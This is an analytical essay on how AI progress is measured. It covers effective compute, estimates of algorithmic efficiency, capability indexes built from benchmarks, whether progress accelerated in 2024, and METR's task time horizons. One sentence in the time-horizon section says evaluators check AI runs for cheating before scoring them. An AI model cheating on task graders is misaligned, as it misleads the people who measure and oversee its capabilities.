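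Suppose that in 2023 a method reached 60 percent on some test with 10^24 FLOP, and in 2025 a new method reached 60 percent with 10^23. The multiplier over the two years is 10, or about 3.2 per year. If a company now trains a model with the new method and 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 10^26 in 2023 terms. That is a hundredfold rise since 2023, of which a factor of ten comes from using more FLOP and another ten from the new method.

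However, the comparison was made at a score of 60 percent, and the 10^25 run will score well above that. Nobody has trained a model with the 2023 method and 10^26 FLOP to see whether it matches that run. The 10^26 figure assumes that the multiplier also holds at higher scores.

### What the estimates compare

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used their capability index to estimate the multiplier. They assumed that a model's index score depends on its training compute *F* as

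score = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is how much the score gains from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They found *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used a single training recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for other models, and among the models that led the field it rose by 0.297 a year. Raising *b* by that much is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell about sixfold a year.

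A rough check supports this. The best score rose by 0.55 a year in total, which at the same slope means effective compute grew 26-fold a year. Removing the sixfold gain from better methods leaves about 4.5-fold growth in physical compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures separately.

The slope is the weak point, because it comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a slope of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A flatter slope means that compute explains less of the improvement, so the method attributes more of it to algorithms. Estimates range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure technology, as the growth that capital and labor don't explain. Any error in a compute estimate or distortion in the capability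 index also ends up in the multiplier.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method and got larger numbers. For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it measured how quickly the size of the smallest training run to have reached each score so far fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across the scores was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

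This method gives erratic results for individual scores. Grok 3, which took an enormous training run, was the first model in the data to pass 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same mark with far less compute. The trend line for that score therefore showed a 30,000-fold yearly gain, though nobody had improved algorithms tenfold in a week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. Rerunning the analysis without them gave an average of 44-fold and the same median, so the critic dropped that objection but still thought the method too sensitive to small choices. The researcher and the critic still made fairly similar forecasts when asked, in effect, how much the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall over the next year. The researcher said about 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

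Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of such studies, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. It also reports a serious objection to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of threefold a year. That estimate wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

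### Catching up and moving ahead

The figures of six and 60 partly measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing level of ability with less compute. Forecasters of the most advanced models need to know how much more ability the leading developers will get from a given amount of compute as methods improve. Catch-up can be observed in the data, but measuring the leaders' gain would require comparing the newest models with old methods run at the newest scale, which nobody does.

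Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know the target is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of the original's ability and took 3 percent of its training compute, a multiplier of about 30 at that level of performance. But the copy couldn't have existed without the original, whose compute the usual count leaves out. Epoch AI points out that the definition of effective compute fails for distillation for this reason. A company whose largest training run is 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model with much less compute, but not to get a better model out of another 10^25 FLOP.

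The Rosetta Stone paper therefore left distilled models out of its main estimate. MIRI included them, reasoning that future developers will in practice learn from existing models. Both choices are reasonable because they suit different questions. Distillation should count in a forecast of when a small group will be able to train a model with a dangerous ability, but not in a forecast of how good the best model will be in 2028. Catch-up progress also isn't always faster than frontier progress. If extra compute brings rapidly shrinking returns at the frontier, a modest improvement in method there could be equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

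In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) also hold performance fixed, but they measure progress in dollars. For Epoch AI, they calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

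The rate of decline depends on how recently a model first reached the score. Costs fall 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year if sustained, but two years later they fall 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. Extending the early rate over two years would therefore overstate the fall, giving 5,600-fold instead of the 169-fold implied by the average rate.

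The thirteenfold figure describes the cost of running models, which also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so it is not an algorithmic multiplier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Including only openly available models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware left about threefold for algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that number with Epoch AI's older threefold estimate and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three imply that requirements halve every six to eight months. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is about the price of running models, the second is about compute for initial training, and the third is an executive's impression.

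### Does the multiplier hold at every scale?

If methods became ten times more efficient every year, those behind DeepSeek's V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have rather similar designs.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is because some improvements help more in larger training runs. They trained small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the design that came before. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results gives a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's.

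The mathematics is simple. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) and the new method's as *C*^(−*a'*). Setting the two losses equal gives

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*a'*).

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is constant, as the usual definition requires. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. For example, with invented exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, it grows as the cube root of *C*, so it doubles whenever compute rises eightfold. A company that raises its compute fourfold a year would then measure algorithmic progress of 59 percent a year without developing any new methods.

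The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The multiplier for these models grows about 63 percent a year when the baseline is LSTMs, but it stays at 2, showing zero progress, when the baseline is ordinary Transformers.

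Epoch AI's earlier study put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues account for about 3,360-fold at 2023's scale. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that comes from the switch to Transformers and from the better balance between parameters and data that the Chinchilla paper introduced. The many smaller changes together add less than tenfold, and multiplying their separate effects overstates the total. When the researchers combined changes whose separate effects multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, they measured a 7.9-fold gain.

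These conclusions require a long extrapolation. The experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, while the 352-fold figure is for runs of 10^22. The researchers also took their adjustments for better data from other studies and left out the later stages of training. Data may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public recipe on each year's public text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Estimates for frontier models are several times higher. This could be because gains grow with scale or because companies use methods they keep secret.

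This matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability grows as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute, until *A* reaches *T*. Capability then stays at *T*^2 however good the algorithms become. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that such a limit would hold. Researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because their employers kept scaling up, so if compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of methods and find them.

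*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) addresses the same worry. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more hardware. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent gains make one less likely, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure progress every few months against their own recent methods. In a hypothetical example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. The growth from 1.1 to 4 would look like continuing discovery only if someone kept comparing with the old baseline over the years in which compute rises. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would test this.

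### When the old method cannot get there

Calculating the multiplier assumes that the old method could reach the target with enough compute. If its performance levels off below the target, the multiplier is infinite and effective compute is undefined.

Estimates of a reasoning model's effective compute can depend heavily on the measure used. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss after initial training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Judged by loss, they have about the same effective compute. On the Rosetta Stone index, which uses a different scale, they score 1.77 and 2.51, and at the average slope that gap corresponds to about 80 times more compute. This estimate assumes that a much larger GPT-4o, with no training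 in reasoning, would have matched o3, which nobody has tested.

Tom Davidson has described a hypothetical case in which the unit fails more severely. In it, a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI, would make each doubling of compute improve capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, in today's terms, equal a little over three successive thousandfold increases. The new paradigm would achieve the same improvement with a little over three doublings, or about ten times the compute, so an advance of ten orders of magnitude in the old unit would be only about one in the new unit.

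Both figures describe the same change in what AI can do, but forecasters can misjudge its size if they read one method's figure as if it came from the other. Someone who hears that algorithms improved "only tenfold" under the new paradigm might expect a small change, but Davidson estimates that it equals more than a decade of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025.

### Years of progress

That last comparison uses a substitute unit, the year of progress at a recent rate. A forecaster chooses a reference period and estimates how long a given improvement at the frontier would have taken at that period's pace. If AI systems improve as much in six months as they did in five typical years, that counts as five years of progress. The unit does not refer to any particular method, so it still applies under a new paradigm.

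On the Rosetta Stone index, the frontier advances 0.55 points a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of about 1.9 years of progress at that pace, although the models were released 2.4 years apart. The ten best models in the late-2025 data were within about 0.2 points of one another, or a little over four months of progress. The frontier's pace includes the effect of growing budgets, so a year of work on algorithms alone would produce less progress. With training compute held fixed, the same study estimates a gain of about 0.3 points a year, or roughly half a year of progress at the frontier's pace.

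For past models, a gap in years can simply be the time between two dates. Future models are harder, because "five years of progress beyond today's best model" refers to a system that does not exist yet. Describing that system requires extending a trend, and the result again depends on the unit used for the trend.

Forecasts that refer to the "recent" pace of progress also need dates. The Rosetta Stone study found a break in the trend around April 2024, when the rise in scores went from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. The break in loss figures is much sharper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. By that measure, one year at the 2026 pace equals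 about seven years at the earlier pace. Two forecasters who both predict "three years of progress in one" may therefore be predicting amounts that differ by a factor of seven if they haven't named their reference period.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the AI Futures Project's model, effective compute rose 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, according to one of the model's authors. The table gives five other estimates of the same increase. The first three convert the 1.05-point gap on the Rosetta Stone index into compute, and the other two compound yearly growth rates over the 2.4 years between the releases.

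| Method | Rise in effective compute |
| --- | --- |
| Index gap, Llama 2 slope (0.20) | About 190-fold |
| Index gap, average slope (0.168) | About 520-fold |
| Index gap, Llama 3.1 slope (0.12) | About 6,300-fold |
| Fivefold compute and threefold algorithms a year | About 670-fold |
| Fivefold compute and tenfold algorithms a year | About 12,000-fold |

The claim of 10,000 is possible but near the top of the range, and it requires something like Epoch AI's newer, higher guess about algorithmic progress. The fivefold growth in compute is also generous, since GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Taken literally, the claim means that OpenAI could have matched GPT-5 by training a model with GPT-4's methods and about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Nobody will test this, since it would take around 200 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

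The number came up in a dispute about run-time spending. A critic of the AI Futures forecast had argued that much recent progress came from letting models compute for longer on each answer, which users must pay for each time. Toby Ord has proposed rough exchange rates between the different kinds of compute. As the AI Futures author reads them, a 10,000-fold gain would equal a million-fold increase in run-time compute if it came entirely from initial training, but only a hundredfold increase if it came from reinforcement learning. In the second case, a customer with enough money could perhaps have gotten GPT-5's performance from GPT-4 by paying for more run-time compute.

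The author replied with METR's curves of performance against tokens used. GPT-4o, standing in for the older GPT-4, levels off at tasks of around ten minutes no matter how many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can do tasks of more than two hours. On ten-minute tasks GPT-5 is, if anything, slightly more expensive. On two-hour tasks the saving is effectively infinite, because GPT-4o can't do them on any budget. The author admits that this is oversimplified, since models have some chance of success at every length. Still, the curves are strong evidence against a single exchange rate between run-time spending and training. The rate depends on how hard the task is, and for long tasks run-time spending can hardly replace training at all.

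The critic's point about cost still holds in a different form. GPT-5 can improve its answers by computing for longer, and GPT-4o mostly cannot. Developers gained that ability in training, so it raises the multiplier, but users pay for it whenever they run the model. MIRI checked its trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that show the effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, beat the larger Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. Measured in training FLOP, that is a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency, but the newer model was more expensive to use because the price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens per answer.

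Run-time costs also fall. The AI Futures author notes that about two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which needed about a fifth of the tokens to get a similarly high score on a set of programming tasks. Each token cost between 1 and 1.7 times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold or more. The author adds that if most of the recent gains came from longer computing at run time, it would be right to assume a slower trend.

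## Benchmark scores and the indexes built from them

To calculate effective compute, researchers have to hold performance fixed, so they need a way to measure it. They usually use a benchmark score or an index that combines many scores. Most charts that people use to argue that AI progress is speeding up or stalling plot these same measures.

### What a percentage leaves out

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent. The newer model had tools, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the older ones. It is clearly better than they are, but the scores don't show by how much.

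Part of the rise comes from how the test's makers chose the questions. They tested candidate questions on the leading models of the day and kept those that the models got wrong, so a low first score was almost guaranteed. If they had doubled the length of the test by adding questions that every leading model could answer, the two scores would have been 54 and 87 percent, and the same progress would have looked half as large.

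Tests also have floors and ceilings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was a much better model. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25 percent, the average score from guessing. The ceiling is often below 100 percent because some answer keys contain mistakes. A test is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling, and it then no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

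How much a model's score can still rise depends on the test as much as on the model. In the same Epoch AI data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, on a medium reasoning setting, scores 78 percent on a mock version of an American high-school math contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath. A successor could gain at most 22 percentage points on the mock contest and 81 on FrontierMath.

Test designers have to trade sensitivity against range, however well they choose their questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this choice for a test of a thousand questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but nearly useless for other models. If the questions range widely in difficulty, the test covers more models, but the results are noisy because only a few questions bear on any one level.

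Even the ranking of models can be doubtful when a test mixes kinds of difficulty. FrontierMath has four tiers of problems, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. In December 2025, two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, seemed to have different strengths on the test. One solved roughly 40 percent of the problems in the lower three tiers and 20 percent of Tier 4, while the other solved roughly 60 percent and 5 percent. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems are given.

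### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

Scoring rules can also distort a trend. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly at a certain size. The pattern worried forecasters because a dangerous ability might appear the same way, with no sign of it in smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the metric. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of full credit is *p*^10. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent, which looks like a sudden jump on a chart.

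The three researchers rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems on which the models had shown such a jump. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They then produced apparently sudden abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

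Later work kept the warning about metrics but weakened the conclusion. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models performed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value, even under metrics that give partial credit. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

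A smooth metric is not necessarily less misleading than an all-or-nothing score. Someone who needs the product of two large numbers can't use an answer with nine of ten digits correct, so for that person the ability does arrive quickly. Forecasters do better to track the smooth metric, which moves first, and then work out what it implies for the all-or-nothing score.

### The index and its formula

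Since no single test lasts long, Epoch AI joins many together in its capability index, the ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

- *C* is the model's capability. This is the number that Epoch AI publishes as the ECI.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as *C*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.
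- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the score rises as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the link function, the assumed curve that turns a gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. Here it is the S-shaped logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which METR also uses to fit time horizons.

Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce a table of scores, many of which are missing. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute figures. A model tested only on old benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as one tested only on new benchmarks, because other models were tested on some of each. To limit the influence of floors and ceilings, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

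The scores do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. One unit on the older scale of the Rosetta Stone paper, where those models scored 1.81 and 2.65, equals about 24 of these points.

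The slope strongly affects how scores convert to points. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming with unusual data, and 0.21 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

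Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, they would go from 20 to 80 percent in under a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. This is why tests whose scores rise steeply with capability saturate so soon.

The rise from 8 to 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam corresponds to a change of 3.5 in α(*C* − *D*). That would be 44 ECI points with WeirdML's slope and 17 with ARC-AGI's. From the two percentages alone, a reader can't tell whether the models improved by a little less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 or by more than twice that gap.

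### What sets the size of a step

If a benchmark has a slope of 1, a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50 percent is level with it, and one that scores 88 percent is two units above. Going from 27 to 50 percent is therefore a gain of one unit, and going from 27 to 88 percent is a gain of three. These sizes come entirely from the logistic curve, so a different curve would give different sizes.

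The Rosetta Stone paper tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. The line fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that a model explains) of 0.868 against 0.864. The two did similarly well at predicting scores the researchers had held back. The table compares the steps the two curves imply, with the line scaled so that the step from 27 to 50 percent is one unit on both.

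| Change in score | Units, S-curve | Units, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 0.17 |

The curves nearly agree in the middle of the range. Near the ceiling, their values for the last four points differ by a factor of ten, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Epoch AI's rule about scores between 10 and 90 percent only reduces the problem, because models that meet the rule keep all their scores, including the extreme ones.

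The critic who compared the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with everything before it has a more basic objection to the index. The index's formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, but there is no particular reason why a coding test and a geography quiz should. Without that assumption, the scores determine little beyond the order of the models, and any change of scale that preserves the order would fit equally well.

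If the index used only benchmarks with equal slopes, a step on the scale would have a fixed meaning, because it would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test. But the real slopes are far from equal. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. The critic argues that even with perfectly matched tests, the scale would measure how well models answer test questions, which is related to ability but need not be proportional to it. This part of the argument seems logically right to me, though it applies just as much to IQ, which psychologists still find useful.

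### Why Epoch AI trusts the scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* also compares the index to an IQ test. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. A slope on the chart means nothing alone, but a change in slope means progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For instance, when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

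The Rosetta Stone index combines benchmark scores into one number. Although it was fitted to those scores alone, it predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85. Its trend barely depended on which benchmarks were included. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also checked whether companies had inflated the results by training for particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies advertise than on others, a gap that equals about two months of progress at the recent pace and could easily be due to chance.

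The critic notes that replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all models hardly changes the trend, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97, and grants that the exact shape of the link function therefore matters little to the broad trend. But rank is a poor measure of pace. If a company releases one big upgrade, the top rank rises by one. If it releases the same improvement in a hundred small installments, the top rank rises by a hundred, and the chart shows a burst of progress that didn't happen. The agreement between the two charts therefore shows that the index is stable, but it doesn't show that the index's steps are equal.

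A single number also hides differences between skills. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's models did the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with four axes. On its axis for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself, the best models were about level with a skilled generalist in summer 2026. On its axis for fluid intelligence, human experts still led. The choice of tests can also change how a model is judged. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that Claude Mythos seemed to be on trend by Epoch AI's index but well ahead of trend by Anthropic's own version. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data.

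A high place on the index does not guarantee useful work either. Six models fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in November 2026, including the top two on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The Rosetta Stone paper found that the index's slope nearly doubled in April 2024, which means progress sped up if a change in slope means a change in the pace of progress. However, the paper's method also reported a speed-up 38 percent of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

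In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI revisited the question with more data and better checks. It fitted two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record between late 2021 and late 2025. The best fit had a bend on 8 April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The 90 percent intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines beat one in about 80 to 90 percent of the resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth curve, so this analysis can't distinguish a sudden bend from gradual acceleration.

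The larger study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This favors curves that forecast well over curves that only fit the past. The conclusions were the same under four ways of preparing the data, one of which fills in the gaps between record-setting models so that a burst of releases isn't mistaken for faster progress.

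The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests all showed a clear acceleration. For all three, two straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size or future course. On the fourth measure, the second version of WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

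In an update with data from September 2026, the two lines rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model without reasoning, Claude 3 Opus, had reached only 126.5. Over the following year the non-reasoning record rose 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 therefore combines a flat year with a fast one, and the fast one began before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, so the flat year may be partly noise. But reasoning was probably not the whole cause of the speedup, and Epoch AI notes that several changes in training came within a few months of each other.

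### Sharper tests as a rival explanation

The critic thinks the tests may have changed more than the pace of progress did. A test that separates models sharply has a steep curve, so a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it does so only if Epoch AI estimates it well. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the estimate is 1, a rise from 27 to 88 percent counts as three units of progress when the real gain was one and a half. If the tests that arrived after 2024 were steeper than estimated, steady progress would look like a speed-up.

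By the critic's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones. The fit at that time included a penalty that pulled all the slopes toward a common value, and without it, the gap grows to about a factor of two. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models improved most. Test-makers tend to write tests for whatever current models are starting to do, so an index made of such tests leans toward those skills just as models are getting better at them.

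The critic suspects that METR's time horizons contain the same flaw, in which case they may not be independent confirmation. The easiest quarter of METR's task suite consists of short software actions, and the rest are longer projects. Models' scores started rising faster at about the point where they had finished the short ones. A long project is a chain of small steps, so, as with the ten-token answer, raising reliability per step from 90 to 95 percent raises success on ten steps from 35 to 60 percent. Longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply. One odd result supports the suspicion. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it had failed lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, apparently because METR's fit uses one slope for both kinds of task.

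| Measure | Speed-up in Epoch AI's study | How the tests could explain the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | Yes | Tests from 2024 onward are steeper and focus more on reasoning |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | Yes | Models moved from short tasks to longer, probably steeper ones |
| Mathematics index | Yes | Its one test from before 2024 is 30 to 40 percent less steep than the others |
| WeirdML, second version | No | It is one test throughout, so the mix of tests did not change |

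WeirdML is the most interesting row because both sides can explain why it shows no acceleration. The critic treats it as a control group because its mix of tests stays constant. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

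I think the critic's account plausibly explains part of the acceleration, but not all of it. Steeper tests don't distort an index if its formula already allows for their slopes. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated a slope for every question and let most of them differ from the typical slope by up to a factor of ten, so a difference of 30 to 40 percent between tests should fit easily. The critic calls the evidence far from conclusive and suggests that the apparently smaller bend in the mathematics index may be wishful reading. The argument about skills is harder to answer, because estimating slopes can't correct for a change in what the tests are about. Epoch AI also warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, and progress on other kinds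 of work may not have sped up as much.

Measures that don't use benchmarks are little help. The loss figures METR analyzed show no break in 2024, but they would have left out much of any speed-up that came from reinforcement learning. A better check would be a single broad test with unchanged questions that many models had taken since 2022 without getting the lowest or highest possible score. WeirdML comes closest, but its record starts too late.

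In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index, and the new method estimates from the data how widely slopes vary. That should reduce the error from pulling the slopes together, though the method still uses a single logistic curve and a single axis. A further gain of 20 points, as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, would take about 17 months at 14 points a year and 40 months at 6. If sharper tests account for some of the faster rate, a forecaster who extends it is also assuming that test-makers will keep writing sharper tests.

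## Task time horizons

A point on Epoch AI's index has little meaning outside the index, so someone who hears that a model has gained ten points doesn't learn which jobs it can now do. METR's time horizon covers a narrower range of skills, mostly software work, but METR states it in hours of human labor, a familiar unit. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an outside scale the key idea of the method, and they cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example.

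### From human hours to a curve

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to training a small machine-learning model. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures a task's length. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. A task usually gets about four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful ones. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half, so slow attempts raise it less.) For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

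METR then gives the AI model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. The time the model takes doesn't count, and it is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Staff check the runs for cheating before they fit a curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, α is the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. At 80 percent success the odds are four to one, so log₂ *t* = (α − ln 4)/β.

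A hypothetical model with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, with *t* in minutes, has a 50 percent horizon of 128 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 32 minutes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found a similar gap in METR's first results, with models reaching 80 percent success on tasks about 14 months, or two doublings, after reaching 50 percent. The hypothetical model's 99 percent horizon is about 80 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, partly because measuring such short ones would require a great many tiny tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

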